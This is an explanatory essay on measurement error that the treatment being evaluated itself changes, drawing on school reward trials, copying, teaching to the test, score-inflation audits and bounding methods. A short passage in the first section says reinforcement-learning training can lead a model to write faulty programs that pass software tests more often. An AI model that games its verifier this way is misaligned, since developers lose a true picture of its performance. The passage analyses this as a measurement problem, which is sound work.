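# Outcome measurement error that responds to the treatment or policy being evaluated

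## The true outcome, the recorded outcome and the gap between them

Outcome measurement error is the difference between the outcome an evaluation records and the outcome the evaluator wants to know about. A test score stands in for what a pupil knows, and a food diary for what a person ate. These measures are always somewhat wrong, and evaluators can often tolerate the error. The problem is harder when the treatment or policy being evaluated changes the error, because comparing records with and without the treatment then mixes any change in the true outcome with the change in the error. Statisticians and epidemiologists call this differential measurement error, and education researchers study much the same thing as score inflation. It also arises in reinforcement learning, a method of training AI models.

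A Mexican school experiment shows the difficulty. In *Aligning Learning Incentives of Students and Teachers*, Behrman, Parker and colleagues (2012) randomly divided 88 high schools with over 40,000 pupils into four groups. In 20 schools, pupils could earn money for their own results on a year-end mathematics test. In another 20, only mathematics teachers could earn it, and in 20 more, pupils, teachers and administrators all could. The remaining 28 schools had no rewards. The rewards were large, at 15,000 pesos (nearly 1,400 dollars) for a tenth-grader who climbed from the lowest of four performance levels to the highest.

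Scores rose a great deal wherever pupils stood to gain, and so did copying. In the third year the researchers flagged about 20 to 24 per cent of eleventh-graders in the two groups with pupil rewards as likely copiers, while the figure for pupils without rewards stayed between 2 and 6 per cent across grades and years. A later analysis by César Martinelli and colleagues, which the American Economic Association's *Learning to cheat* (2018) summarises, put cheating higher, at 5 to 7.5 per cent without rewards and at 11 per cent rising to 30 per cent over three years where pupils were paid. When Behrman and colleagues replaced the copiers' scores with predicted ones, the third-year effects for tenth-graders shrank by about a quarter but were still big, at 0.63 standard deviations (SD, the usual unit for test-score effects) in the schools that rewarded everyone. This leaves open whether the pupils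 learned more mathematics, and how much more.

### Potential outcomes and the record

The effect of the rewards on one pupil is the difference between what the pupil would know at the end of the year with the rewards and what the same pupil would know without them. Hernán and Robins (2020), in *Causal Inference*, call these two outcomes the potential outcomes. Nobody can observe both, because the pupil either attends a school with rewards or does not. Evaluators therefore estimate the average treatment effect instead, which is the average of this difference over many pupils.

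Random assignment makes it possible to estimate that average. If a lottery decides which schools get the rewards, pupils in the schools with and without rewards are alike on average before the programme starts, so the untreated group shows roughly what would have happened to the treated group without the programme. The difference between the two groups' average outcomes estimates the average effect.

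It estimates the effect on whatever the evaluator wrote down, though. Call the true outcome *Y* and the recorded outcome *R*, and write 1 for "with the treatment" and 0 for "without it". Each pupil has two true potential outcomes and two recorded ones:

*R*(1) = *Y*(1) + *e*(1)

*R*(0) = *Y*(0) + *e*(0)

The measurement error *e* is the recorded outcome minus the true outcome. *Transportability of Outcome Measurement Error Correction* (2019) uses the same setup and allows both the average and the spread of the error to differ between the treated and the untreated.

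Suppose a pupil's knowledge merits 50 points without rewards and 53 with them. Without rewards, the pupil does not try very hard on the test and scores 47, an error of −3. With rewards, the pupil tries, copies a few answers from a neighbour and scores 58, an error of +5. The recorded gain is 11 points, but the true gain is 3. The other 8 points are the effect of the rewards on the error, and assigning the rewards by lottery does not remove them.

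### Three types of error

Not all errors do this kind of damage. Nab, Groenwold and colleagues (2018), in *Measurement Error in Continuous Endpoints in Randomised Trials*, classify them by what they depend on. Their example is a trial of iron supplements in pregnancy, in which women who took iron had 6.9 grams more haemoglobin per litre of blood than women on a placebo. The trial used blood drawn from a vein, and Nab and colleagues simulated what it would have found with capillary samples, which are easier to take but less accurate, under different assumptions about their errors.

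| Type of error | What it depends on | Simulated example | Average estimated effect (true effect 6.9) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classical | Nothing; it is pure noise | Readings scatter more widely in both groups | about 6.9 |
| Systematic | The true outcome | Readings also come out 5 per cent too high in both groups | 7.2 |
| Differential | The treatment | Readings come out 5 per cent too high in the iron group only | 13.3 |

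Classical error costs precision. In the simulation it raised the chance of missing the real effect from about 20 to 38 per cent, but it left the estimate right on average, and a larger trial can buy the precision back. Systematic error stretches or shrinks an effect in proportion. It cannot create one from nothing, since 5 per cent of zero is zero. (An error that adds the same constant to everybody's reading cancels out of the comparison altogether.)

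Differential error can exaggerate a real effect or create a false one. An error of 5 per cent of the haemoglobin reading is nearly as large as the benefit of the iron, so the measured effect almost doubled. If the iron had done nothing, the simulated trial would still have produced a statistically significant effect 48 per cent of the time, rather than the 5 per cent its test allows for. A larger sample makes this worse because it makes the estimate more precise without removing the bias.

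More exactly, error is differential when its distribution, given the true outcome, differs between treated and untreated units. *Simple Sensitivity Analysis for Differential Measurement Error* (2018) uses nearly the same idea, measuring the strength of differential error by the treatment's effect on the measurement among people with the same true outcome. For example, pupils who have been offered money might score higher on average than pupils who know just as much but have not been offered any. The definition also covers a milder case, in which one group's records are only noisier. Nab and colleagues show that the estimated effect is then still right on average, and only the usual calculation of its uncertainty is wrong.

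### How a treatment reaches the record

The most direct route is falsification, in which someone alters or fabricates the record itself. A teacher corrects answer sheets after the test, or a pupil copies. To prevent tampering by teachers, the Mexican programme had education ministry staff bring the tests to the schools, supervise them and take every copy away. Behrman and colleagues found no more copying where only teachers could earn money than where nobody could, which suggests that the precaution worked on teachers, but it did not stop pupils from copying.

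Coaching changes the teaching rather than the record, so that scores on one particular test rise more than the knowledge the test is supposed to sample. Koretz (2015), in *Adapting Educational Measurement to the Demands of Test-Based Accountability*, gives an example from New York. One seventh-grade standard required pupils to compare numbers written in scientific notation, such as 3 × 10⁵. Over four years the state set five questions on it, and four of them asked pupils to pick the largest of four numbers, all with base 10. A teacher who has noticed this can show pupils how to answer without knowing what an exponent is, by picking the number with the largest raised figure and, if two tie, the one with the larger figure in front.

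Koretz reserves "coaching" for tricks of this kind, which exploit incidental features of a test, and uses "reallocation" for shifting teaching time towards the content that the test happens to cover. Over four years, New York's eighth-grade tests covered one algebra standard, on angles and parallel lines, six times, and never covered another, on representing numerical information in several ways. A class that drops the second standard to practise the first will learn real geometry, but its score will overstate how much algebra it knows. Both coaching and reallocation raise scores by more than they raise the knowledge the test is meant to represent, and an evaluator who has only the scores cannot tell either of them from better teaching.

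The remaining route is a change in reporting or detection. Aaby and Siddique (2021), in *Effects of differential measurement error in self-reported diet*, point out that people in a diet trial who have just been told to eat less salt may under-report their intake to look compliant. Doctors who know which patients received the new drug may rate those patients' borderline symptoms as less severe. *Sensitivity Analysis for Binary Outcome Misclassification in Randomization Tests via Integer Programming* (2022) adds that some treatments improve or interfere with detection of the outcome being measured. If a treatment involves extra scans, for instance, doctors will find tumours in the treated group that they would have missed in the untreated group.

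Measurement error can respond to treatment without anyone cheating or even knowing that the record is changing. Aaby and Siddique note that people in a diet programme may report what they eat more accurately because the programme teaches them to judge portion sizes. This improvement biases the evaluation because the untreated group goes on making the old mistakes, so the comparison now includes the difference in reporting accuracy between the groups.

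The Mexican trial has an innocent error of the same sort, and it may be bigger than the copying. Pupils in the schools without rewards had little or no reason to try hard on the test. If they left blank some questions that they could have answered, their scores understated their knowledge, and the trial overstated the effect of the rewards. Behrman and colleagues calculated how large this error could be. If the whole gap between schools with pupil rewards and schools with none came from effort on the day, the third-year effect for tenth-graders in the schools that rewarded everyone would fall from 0.63 SD to 0.31. The researchers thought this assumption too harsh, partly because the untreated pupils' raw scores were similar in all three years, when declining effort should have lowered them. That is a fair argument that effort did not decline, but it is weaker evidence against effort having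 been low from the start.

### Two problems that look similar

A treatment can also change who gets measured. Glewwe, Ilias and Kremer (2010), in *Teacher Incentives*, found that a reward scheme that penalised Kenyan teachers for pupils who missed the exam raised exam participation. If weak pupils sit the exam in one group and stay at home in the other, the averages will differ even when every score is accurate. This is a selection problem, and the remedy is to follow up the missing pupils, which would not correct an inaccurate score. Selection seems to have been a minor problem in the Mexican trial. About 86 per cent of enrolled pupils in the schools without rewards took the first-year test, about 3 percentage points fewer than in the schools that paid pupils, and this difference could be due to chance.

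Measurement can also change the true outcome. A person who has to write down every biscuit may eat fewer. The Measurement Toolkit's *Error and bias*, a guide to measuring diet and physical activity, lists such behaviour changes as examples of random error, which seems to confuse a change in what people eat with a mistake in recording it. The diary may be accurate even though keeping it changed what the person ate. If both groups in a trial keep the same diary, the trial gives a valid answer about people who keep diaries, and the only open question is whether that answer holds for anyone else. If researchers watch the treated group more closely than the untreated one, the trial measures the combined effect of the treatment and the extra watching.

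### What counts as error depends on the target

How much error there is in the score of the pupil who picks the largest exponent depends on what the evaluator wants to know, even though the answer sheet is the same. If the evaluator wants to know how well pupils answer questions in that one format, there is no error, because the pupil really has become better at it. If the evaluator wants to know whether the pupil understands scientific notation, most of the gain is error.

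Koretz uses the term "target of inference" for what the evaluator wants to know, and argues that an official list of standards is usually too narrow to serve as one. He imagines an employer in the Virginia suburbs of Washington who hires school leavers from Virginia, Maryland and the District of Columbia. The three jurisdictions had different mathematics standards for years, but the employer would hardly expect recruits from each to know different mathematics. For that employer, a score gain that depends on the details of Virginia's test is partly inflation, even if Virginia's teachers followed their standards exactly.

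Whether a programme counts as a success can depend on the choice of target. The Mexican reward test closely followed a demanding curriculum. Twelfth-graders also sat a national mathematics test, which had very different content and carried no programme money. On the reward test, third-year twelfth-graders in the schools that rewarded everyone were 0.57 SD ahead after the correction for copying. On the national test they were 0.18 SD ahead, which was not distinguishable from zero, and pupils in the schools that rewarded pupils alone were 0.19 SD behind. Behrman and colleagues could not say whether this was because the content differed or because the paid pupils were saving their effort for the test that paid. An evaluator can call the programme a success if the target is the curriculum, but has much less evidence of success if the target is general mathematical competence.

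Bynum, Perrett and colleagues (2026) point out in *Not Just Why, but When and for Whom* that, in trials generally, analysts partly assume how much of a measured outcome is signal and how much is noise, because the data alone often cannot separate the two. This is a good reason to declare the target before the results come in, since an evaluator who waits can always find some target for which the scores contain no error.

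### The same parts in reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning trains a model by trial and error. The model produces an output, such as a short computer program, a verifier scores it, and the training procedure adjusts the model to make high-scoring outputs more likely. The score is the reward, and the rule by which the model chooses its outputs is the trained policy, which is unrelated to public policy. The verifier can be an automatic check such as a set of software tests, a second model trained to predict human ratings (a reward model), or a human judge. The reward is the recorded outcome, and success at the task the developers intended is the true outcome. Training is the treatment, because developers want to know how much it improves the outputs. Suppose that the verifier passes 2 per cent of faulty programs before training and 20 per cent afterwards. The verifier has not changed,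 but more of the faulty programs that the model now writes have faults that the software tests miss. The error in the reward therefore depends on the treatment, as does the error in a copied test score.

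## Why randomization does not remove an error that depends on the treatment

A lottery makes the treated and untreated groups alike, on average, even in how readily their pupils would copy if money were at stake. Measurement errors therefore cancel when the groups are compared, unless the treatment changes those errors.

### The bias identity

Subtracting each pupil's recorded outcome without the treatment, *R*(0), from the one with it, *R*(1), and averaging over all pupils gives

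recorded effect = true effect + (mean error if treated − mean error if untreated)

The part in brackets is the error gap. If a programme raises pupils' true mathematics scores by 2 points and raises the mean error from 1 point to 4, the error gap is 3 points and the recorded gain is 5 points.

The lottery made the groups alike even in their potential errors, since either group would have a mean error of 4 points if treated and 1 point if untreated. But the trial compares one group's errors under treatment with the other group's errors without it, and those differ by 3 points on average.

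*Transportability of Outcome Measurement Error Correction* derives the same formula for diet trials. The bias depends only on the gap in error between the treatment and control groups, not on the size of the errors. The gap can also be negative. If a programme teaches 5 points' worth of mathematics and ends copying that used to add 5 points, the trial will record no effect.

Adding pupils narrows the confidence interval but does not remove the error. Suppose that scores have a standard deviation of 10 points and that the trial has 50 pupils in each group. A typical 95 per cent confidence interval then runs from about 1 to 9 points. It is centred on 5 rather than the true gain of 2, but intervals this wide still contain the true gain about two times in three. With 5,000 pupils in each group, the interval runs from about 4.6 to 5.4 and practically never contains the true gain.

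### No regression to get wrong

A regression of the wrong shape causes a different kind of bias. Suppose a researcher fits a straight line to test scores against hours of tutoring, when the first five hours help a great deal and the next five hardly at all. The line understates the benefit of the early hours and overstates the benefit of the later ones. The researcher can fix this by fitting a curve, and with enough data can see from the scores that the line fits badly.

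A regression of scores on a randomized yes-or-no treatment gives the difference between two average scores. A straight line always fits two averages, so there is no curve to choose, but the estimate is still biased because one average contains 3 more points of error than the other. Adjusting for pupils' earlier scores or family income makes the estimate more precise but does not remove this bias. The error gap may differ between strong and weak pupils, but it still averages 3 points across all pupils.

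Bynum and colleagues consider an ideal case, an imaginary trial in which a coin flip decides which schools pilot a new curriculum and the researcher specifies every functional form correctly. They show that researchers can still go wrong if they are careless about whose effect they are estimating, and when. But the measurement errors in their model are accidents, such as an unusually harsh marker or a scanner that misreads faint pencil. The model assumes these errors are independent of the curriculum, so they do not bias the estimated average effect. If the markers knew which schools had the new curriculum and marked those schools generously, the estimated average effect would be wrong even with every functional form correct.

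### Yes-or-no outcomes

Many outcomes are yes or no, such as whether a pupil passed or whether a child was bullied. The record can then go wrong in two ways, by missing a true case or by showing a false one. Sensitivity is the share of true cases that the record shows as cases, and specificity is the share of non-cases that it shows as non-cases. In each arm of a trial (each of the groups that the lottery creates),

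recorded rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

Suppose that an anti-bullying programme reduces the share of pupils who are bullied from 20 to 15 per cent. It also encourages bullied pupils to report the bullying, which raises the share who do so from 50 to 80 per cent. Nobody makes a false report. The recorded rate is then 10 per cent without the programme (half of 20) and 12 per cent with it (four-fifths of 15). In the trial, recorded bullying is therefore a fifth higher with the programme, even though actual bullying is a quarter lower.

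If half of the bullied pupils in each arm had reported the bullying, the recorded rate would have fallen from 10 to 7.5 per cent, which is too small a fall but in the right direction. Jiang and Ding (2019), in *Measurement errors in the binary instrumental variable model*, prove that error in a yes-or-no outcome shrinks the estimated effect but keeps its sign whenever sensitivity and specificity are the same in both arms and a true case is more likely than a non-case to be recorded as a case. Their model also covers trials in which some people do not take the treatment they were offered. When everybody takes it, the result applies to the simple difference between the arms.

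The recorded effect is therefore a lower bound on the true effect, and the upper bound can be much higher. One of Jiang and Ding's examples is a trial that gave vitamin A supplements to randomly chosen villages in Indonesia. Among infants who actually received the supplements, the recorded effect was an increase of 0.3 percentage points in survival to twelve months. If the survival records contained the same errors in both arms, the true effect could be anywhere from 0.3 to 25 percentage points.

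The floor disappears once the error depends on the treatment. Jiang and Ding's formula for that case applies a separate correction to each arm:

true rate = (recorded rate − (1 − specificity)) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

For the pupils in the anti-bullying programme this gives 0.12 ÷ 0.8, or 15 per cent, which is the correct figure. An evaluator who knew all four rates could calculate the effect exactly, and one who knew only a range for each rate could calculate a range for it.

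False cases can also reverse an effect. Jiang and Ding show that if sensitivity and specificity add up to the same total in both arms, a recorded increase corresponds to a true decrease whenever the share of non-cases recorded as cases rises by more than the recorded rate does. For example, a programme might make school staff quicker to write an incident down, whether or not it was really bullying, so that they record 86 per cent of true cases instead of 80, and 8 per cent of non-cases instead of 2. If the recorded rate rises from 10 to 14 per cent, the true rate has fallen from about 10.3 to 7.7 per cent.

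Ordinary programmes can change both behaviour and how it is recorded. *Estimating the average treatment effect in cluster-randomized trials with misclassified outcomes* (Isenberg, Mitra and colleagues, 2025) describes ASPIRE, an American trial of two ways to get children's doctors to talk to parents about storing guns safely and to offer them a free cable lock. All the clinics received a template in the electronic health record that reminded clinicians to do this and asked them to note whether they had, and some clinics also received practical support. The true outcome is whether the parent got the advice and the offer, but for most visits the only record is the clinician's note. Because the support may change what clinicians write down as well as what they do, Isenberg and colleagues let the error rates differ between the arms, which earlier methods had not allowed, and estimate them from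 a survey of parents.

### Two worlds with the same data

Without something like that survey, an evaluator cannot work out the error gap from the trial, because two worlds with different true effects can produce the same data.

| | World A | World B |
|---|---|---|
| Untreated pupils (true + error = recorded) | 50 + 0 = 50 | 50 + 0 = 50 |
| Treated pupils (true + error = recorded) | 55 + 0 = 55 | 52 + 3 = 55 |
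| True gain | 5 | 2 |
| Error gap | 0 | 3 |
| Recorded gain | 5 | 5 |

The two worlds can match in every score as well as in their averages. To turn World A into World B, we subtract 3 points from what each pupil would know with the treatment and add 3 points to the error in that pupil's treated score. This works for any spread of scores and leaves both of the pupil's potential scores unchanged. For any given lottery result, the two worlds therefore produce the same dataset. A statistical method turns a dataset into an answer, so it must give the same answer in both worlds. That answer must be wrong in at least one of them, because the true effect is 5 points in World A and 2 points in World B.

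The argument also works with numbers other than 3. If we moved 5 points instead, the programme would have taught nothing, and if we moved 8, it would have done harm. Only the limits of the scale restrict how many points we can move. In statistical terms, the data do not identify the effect.

The usual checks on a trial give the same results in both worlds. The two groups had similar scores before the programme, few pupils dropped out, and the result is statistically significant. Repeating the trial in another city would give 5 again if the programme affected the test there in the same way.

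Rambachan, Singh and Viviano (2024), in *Program Evaluation with Remotely Sensed Outcomes*, study experiments that use satellite images or phone records in place of direct measures of outcomes such as poverty. They note that even with random assignment, an imperfect measurement is generally not enough to identify an average effect without further assumptions, a result they credit to Horowitz and Manski (1995), in *Identification and Robustness with Contaminated and Corrupted Data*. A matching result holds for verifiers in reinforcement learning.

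### What assumptions buy

An evaluator who cannot estimate the error gap may still be able to put bounds on it. Suppose the evaluator is confident that the mean error in each arm is between 0 and 3 points. The gap is then between −3 (a mean error of 0 for treated pupils and 3 for untreated pupils) and 3 (the reverse), so a recorded gain of 5 means a true gain of between 2 and 8. If the evaluator also believes that the treatment cannot lower the error, the gap is between 0 and 3 and the true gain is between 2 and 5.

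In both cases the programme did some good, but that conclusion depends on the limits assumed for the error. Pupils with nothing to gain may not try, as may have happened in the Mexican trial, and their mean error is then below zero. If the untreated pupils' mean error could be as low as −3, the true gain could be anything from −1 to 8, and the evaluator could no longer rule out that the programme did no good. The assumption that treatment cannot lower the error is reasonable for copying under cash rewards, but poor for a diet programme that teaches people to judge portion sizes, since they may have been overstating what they ate before the programme.

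Imai and Yamamoto (2008), in *Causal Inference with Measurement Error*, show how much can depend on the choice of assumptions. They study a national forum in São Tomé and Príncipe, where citizens met in small groups with randomly assigned leaders to discuss how to spend expected oil money. The question was whether leaders could steer their groups towards their own preferences. Researchers asked leaders for their preferences only after the discussions, when a leader might have adopted the group's view or wanted to look influential. The error is in the treatment rather than the outcome, but the difficulty is similar. With random assignment as the only assumption, the effect could be anywhere from −1 to 1, the full range of possible values.

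On one question about road building, Imai and Yamamoto assumed that the leaders' reports were positively correlated with their original preferences, and that leaders reported truthfully whenever the group had agreed with them. This put the effect between −0.86 and 0.19. When they instead assumed that each group made the same kind of error on two similar transport questions, the range was 0.48 to 0.78. Neither assumption is unreasonable, but only the second rules out a negative effect. They concluded that the experiment could not settle whether leaders had influence.

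### When only some of the records are wrong

Investigators can sometimes put an upper limit on the share of wrong records more easily than on the size of the errors. For example, they may think that pupils or teachers falsified at most 5 per cent of the answer sheets, but not know what the true scores were. Horowitz and Manski (1992), in *Identification and Robustness in the Presence of Errors in Data*, the working paper behind their 1995 article, give bounds that require a known limit on this share but no assumptions about the values in the wrong records.

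For a yes-or-no outcome, the bounds are the recorded rate plus or minus that limit. Their example uses US Census Bureau figures on household income in 1989. Some households refused an interview or left income questions blank, and the Bureau estimated the missing values. This affected at most 12.1 per cent of households. In the published figures, 51.5 per cent of households had incomes below 30,000 dollars. Without any assumption about how accurate the Bureau's estimates are, the true share could be anywhere from 39.4 to 63.6 per cent.

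Horowitz and Manski call this corrupted data. The bounds are tighter for contaminated data, where errors are independent of the true value. In the income example, that would mean households with missing answers had the same distribution of incomes as other households, and the range would narrow to between 44.8 and 58.6 per cent. This assumption will seldom hold for falsified test scores, because pupils who know little have more reason to copy.

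An evaluator has to allow for wrong records in both arms of a trial, so the range of possible effects is as wide as the two arms' ranges combined. In the anti-bullying example, the record is wrong for 10 per cent of untreated pupils (the half of the true 20 per cent who kept quiet) and for 3 per cent of treated ones. An evaluator who knew those two shares but nothing else about the errors could put the true rate at 0 to 20 per cent without the programme and 9 to 15 per cent with it. The effect could then be anything from a fall of 11 percentage points to a rise of 15, a range that includes the true fall of 5.

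The error in an average can be bounded only if the scale has a top and a bottom, since a single false record could otherwise move the mean by any amount. Suppose a test is marked from 0 to 100, and the recorded mean is 50 for untreated pupils and 55 for treated ones. All the untreated scores are genuine, and at most 5 per cent of the treated ones are false. In the worst case, the false scores are the highest ones, averaging 95, and belong to pupils who would have earned 0. Correcting them takes 4.75 points off the treated mean and leaves a gain of 0.25. In the opposite case, the false scores are the lowest ones, averaging 15, and belong to pupils who would have earned 100, so the true gain is 9.25. The evaluator can reasonably assume that nobody falsifies scores to lower them, which caps the gain at 5. Even then, falsifying 5 per cent of the treated scores could account for almost all of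 the recorded gain.

This approach fails if coaching raises almost every treated pupil's score by a few points, because the share of wrong records is then close to 100 per cent and the bounds exclude nothing. A limit on the mean error suits coaching much better. The approach also requires somebody to supply the share of wrong records. The Census Bureau knew which households had not answered, but a school authority does not know how many answer sheets teachers altered.

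Horowitz and Manski anticipate the objection that reporting a single figure at least avoids guessing this share. They reply that nobody can tell how far off the single figure is without a limit on the share, and that once a limit is set, the figure adds nothing to the bounds. That seems right, although a range from a large fall to a large rise gives little help to anyone deciding whether to fund the programme.

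### How much error it would take

Imai and Yamamoto describe sensitivity analysis as limiting how badly the assumptions can fail if a given conclusion is to hold, whereas bounds limit the conclusions that given assumptions allow. For a difference in average scores the calculation is simple, because a recorded gain of 5 disappears if the error gap is 5. The evaluator then has to judge whether a gap of that size is believable.

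For yes-or-no outcomes, *Simple Sensitivity Analysis for Differential Measurement Error* gives a similarly short rule in terms of the risk ratio, which is the rate with the treatment divided by the rate without it. The evaluator asks by what factor the treatment multiplies the chance that a true case is recorded as a case, asks the same about a non-case, and takes the larger answer as the error factor. If the treatment truly raises the rate or leaves it unchanged, the true risk ratio is at least the recorded one divided by the error factor. Suppose the recorded pass rate doubles from 20 to 40 per cent, and the treatment makes pupils at any given level of knowledge at most 1.25 times as likely to be recorded as passing. The true pass rate is then at least 1.6 times as high with the treatment as without it. Measurement error could account for the whole recorded increase only if the error factor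 were 2 or more.

In the anti-bullying example, the recorded ratio is 1.2, and the programme makes a bullied pupil 1.6 times as likely to report the bullying. Since 1.6 is more than 1.2, the rule correctly implies that the recorded increase may not be real.

The rule needs one number instead of the full formula's four, but it can be very cautious when false cases start out rare. Suppose that cheating raises the share of undeserving pupils who pass from 2 to 10 per cent, and that everyone who deserves to pass does so. The ratio of those shares is 5, far above the recorded ratio of 2, so the rule gives no reassurance that the improvement is real. Under the full formula, the true pass rates are about 18 and 33 per cent, a ratio of 1.8, so most of the improvement is real. An evaluator who has even a rough idea of the actual rates should use them in the full formula.

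The same method can test a confidence interval. In the paper's worked example, a study of 2,279 mothers in Peru, women with little social support during pregnancy had 1.51 times the odds of depression (interval 1.03 to 2.22). The women reported their support and their symptoms at the same time, so depression may have affected their answers about support, which would be an error in the recorded cause rather than the outcome. To produce the entire association, depression would have had to change the odds of a given answer about support by a factor of about 1.5, which the paper calls moderately strong but not entirely implausible. A factor of 1.03 would be enough to make the interval include no association.

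Measurement error that depends on the treatment can explain away a result even when it is weaker than the confounding needed to do the same. A confounder is an outside cause that makes treated and untreated people differ, and it biases the result only if it is linked to both the treatment and the outcome. To explain away a risk ratio of 1.1, an unmeasured confounder would need a risk ratio of at least 1.43 with each of them. A direct effect of the treatment on how the outcome is recorded would need a risk ratio of only 1.1. Randomization removes confounding on average but leaves this measurement error in place.

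For test scores and other continuous outcomes, the corresponding rule is to subtract the treatment's direct effect on the record, meaning the amount by which it changes the scores of people with the same true outcome. This assumes that the record moves one for one with the truth. If an extra point of knowledge adds only 0.8 points to the score, the evaluator must also divide by 0.8. A recorded gain of 5 with a direct effect of 3 then implies a true gain of 2.5 rather than 2. (The bias identity still holds. The error gap is 2.5, because the test also misses a fifth of what the pupils learned.)

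Rambachan and colleagues apply the same reasoning to satellite images, including in the case of an Indian programme that paid farmers not to burn their fields after harvest. Suppose that an index of charring in the images is 0.5 higher for burned fields than for unburned ones, and 0.05 lower on average among farmers offered the payment than among those who were not. Dividing 0.05 by 0.5 suggests that the offer reduced burning by 10 percentage points. This assumes that the offer changes the image only by changing whether farmers burn, and that burned fields look the same in the trial as in the separate data that linked images to burning.

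A farmer might instead burn the field and plough it early, which would hide the charring. If such behaviour could shift the index by at most 0.02 among fields with the same true outcome, the reduction in burning is between 6 and 14 points. The shift would have to be 0.05 to account for the whole effect. Rambachan and colleagues recommend reporting that break-even figure, and choosing features of the image that the treatment is unlikely to affect except by changing the outcome. They can argue for a small limit on physical grounds, because a contract has no direct effect on the infrared light that charred soil reflects. Paying for test scores can easily change what pupils do in the exam room, so an evaluator of a reward scheme needs evidence about the error before setting such a low limit.

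## Comparing a rewarded test with an independent one

Researchers can look for the error by giving pupils a second test in the same subject, called an audit test, with no money or penalties attached to the results. If pupils have learned more of the subject, their scores should rise on both tests. If scores rise only on the rewarded test, the gain is probably score inflation, meaning a rise in scores beyond the rise in knowledge.

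A sound audit test would let the evaluator tell the previous section's World A from World B, because pupils would gain 5 points on it in World A and only 2 in World B. A larger trial with only the rewarded test would not, because scores on that test are identical in both worlds.

To see what the comparison measures, put both tests on one scale and suppose that they have the same true outcome. Each recorded gain is the true gain plus the change in that test's error. Subtracting one from the other removes the true gain:

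gain on rewarded test − gain on audit test = change in error on rewarded test − change in error on audit test

The difference equals score inflation only if the last term is zero. It will not be zero if pupils stop trying on the audit test or if different pupils start taking it. And if the two tests cover different content, they do not measure the same true outcome. Most arguments about these studies concern one of these problems.

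### How a sound test can give inflated scores

A test can only sample a subject. Koretz (2008), in *Measuring Up*, imagines a magazine publisher who wants interns with large vocabularies. A typical high school student knows about 11,000 root words, according to Education Week's (2008) summary of the example, and the publisher tests 40 of them, or one in 275. Forty words are enough to rank the applicants roughly, if the publisher picks words that some applicants know and others do not.

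Suppose someone teaches every applicant the 40 words just before the test. Most of them score high, and the ranking mainly shows who paid attention to the lesson. There is nothing wrong with the 40 words, and the applicants do know them, but their scores are no longer much of a guide to how many of the other 10,960 they know. The publisher could discover this by testing them on a second list of 40 equally hard words that they weren't taught.

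States usually change their test questions from year to year, so teachers cannot teach the exact questions, but they can often predict the type, as they could with New York's questions on scientific notation. Koretz describes this with two weights. The test weight of a topic or question format is how much the score depends on it, and its inference weight is how much it matters to the conclusion someone wants to draw from the score. On a short test, many important topics have a test weight of zero. An incidental feature such as the multiple-choice format can also affect scores despite having no inference weight. Scores become inflated when teachers concentrate on whatever has more test weight than inference weight.

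Teachers can do this more easily if the test weights stay the same from year to year. Koretz argues in *Alignment, High Stakes, and the Inflation of Test Scores* (2005) that matching the test more closely to the official curriculum is not enough to prevent this, because a matched test is still a small sample of the curriculum.

### An old test brought back

*The Effects of High-Stakes Testing On Achievement* (Koretz, Linn and colleagues, 1991) was the first study to measure score inflation. The researchers worked in a large, poor, unnamed urban district that used one commercial multiple-choice test until 1986 and then switched to another. In 1990 they gave the old test to 840 third-graders in 36 schools.

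The results are in grade equivalents, where 4.3 is the typical score of a pupil three months into fourth grade. The national average for third-graders at the time of testing was 3.7.

| Median school's score | Mathematics | Reading |
|---|---|---|
| Old test, 1986 (its last year) | 4.25 | 3.8 |
| New test, 1987 (its first year) | 3.7 | 3.0 |
| New test, 1990 | 4.3 | 3.1 |
| Old test again, 1990 | 3.8 | 3.4 |

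The district's published mathematics results dipped in 1987 and then recovered fully. But on the old test, the third-graders of 1990 were about four months behind those of 1986. The old test's national norms were also seven years older than the new test's. With more recent norms, the median school scored six months lower on the old test than on the new one. Five of the 36 schools scored at least a year lower, and one scored more than three years lower.

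The reading results are less clear. Scores on the old test again fell by about four months between 1986 and 1990, but scores on the new test never returned to their level before the switch. By 1990, after the researchers adjusted for the newer norms, the median school did about equally well on both tests, so there was little inflation for the audit test to detect, at least in that school.

Pupils had no reason to try hard on a test for researchers, which could have lowered their scores. To check this, Koretz and colleagues gave about 135 pupils a parallel form of the new test, with different questions of the same kind. Scores on it were within one month of the official scores. Low effort therefore cannot easily explain a gap of six months in mathematics, unless practice from taking the official test a few weeks earlier offset it.

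The researchers would have found no inflation if they had used only the parallel form, because pupils whom teachers had prepared for one form were equally ready for the other. An audit test has to cover the same subject without sharing the features that teachers can predict. Koretz and colleagues wrote one such test themselves, with open-ended questions, and used pupils in two other districts to put it on the same scale as the district's test. Pupils scored seven months lower on it than on the official test in mathematics, and three months lower in reading.

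### Stakes or lax security?

Richard Phelps disputes this research's explanation for inflated scores, arguing in *The Source of Lake Wobegon* (2010) that they arise because schools handle tests carelessly or dishonestly, whatever the stakes. Phelps also complains that the 1991 study doesn't identify its district or tests, which makes it hard for anyone else to check.

Phelps's main evidence comes from John Cannell, a West Virginia physician who found in 1987 that every state was reporting that its elementary pupils scored above the national average. Phelps says all but one of the tests in Cannell's reports had low stakes, because no law or regulation attached serious consequences to them. But schools could often read the questions in advance, give pupils extra time, reuse the same test form for years and mark the papers themselves. Phelps found more score inflation in states with generally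 low achievement, whether or not the state also had a high-stakes testing programme.

Part of this dispute is about what counts as high stakes. Koretz includes any strong pressure to raise scores, and says that teachers in the 1991 district felt such pressure although they faced none of the formal sanctions that later became common. Under that definition, a league table in the local newspaper is enough to give a test high stakes, and many of Cannell's tests had them.

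The parallel form helps show whether teachers drilled pupils on the actual questions or corrected their answer sheets (which also leaves statistical traces). If they had done either, the official scores should have been well above those on the parallel form, which the teachers had never seen. They were not, so a leak of the questions is a poor explanation for the gap in that district, though 135 pupils is a small sample. Locking the papers away also does not stop teachers from predicting questions from previous years.

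Phelps has a good point about causes, however. The study did not include a district that had used the new test for years without pressure to raise scores, so it can show that scores were inflated but not how much lower stakes would have reduced the inflation. High stakes and poor security could both have contributed, since teachers under pressure have a motive to inflate scores and poor security gives them the opportunity.

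### Kentucky and the pupils who were not tested

Researchers can rarely bring back an old test, so most later studies use the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP) as the independent test. The US government gives NAEP to a sample of pupils in every state, usually every two years. The results have no consequences for pupils or teachers. Each pupil answers only a fraction of the questions, so NAEP can cover far more of a subject than an ordinary test.

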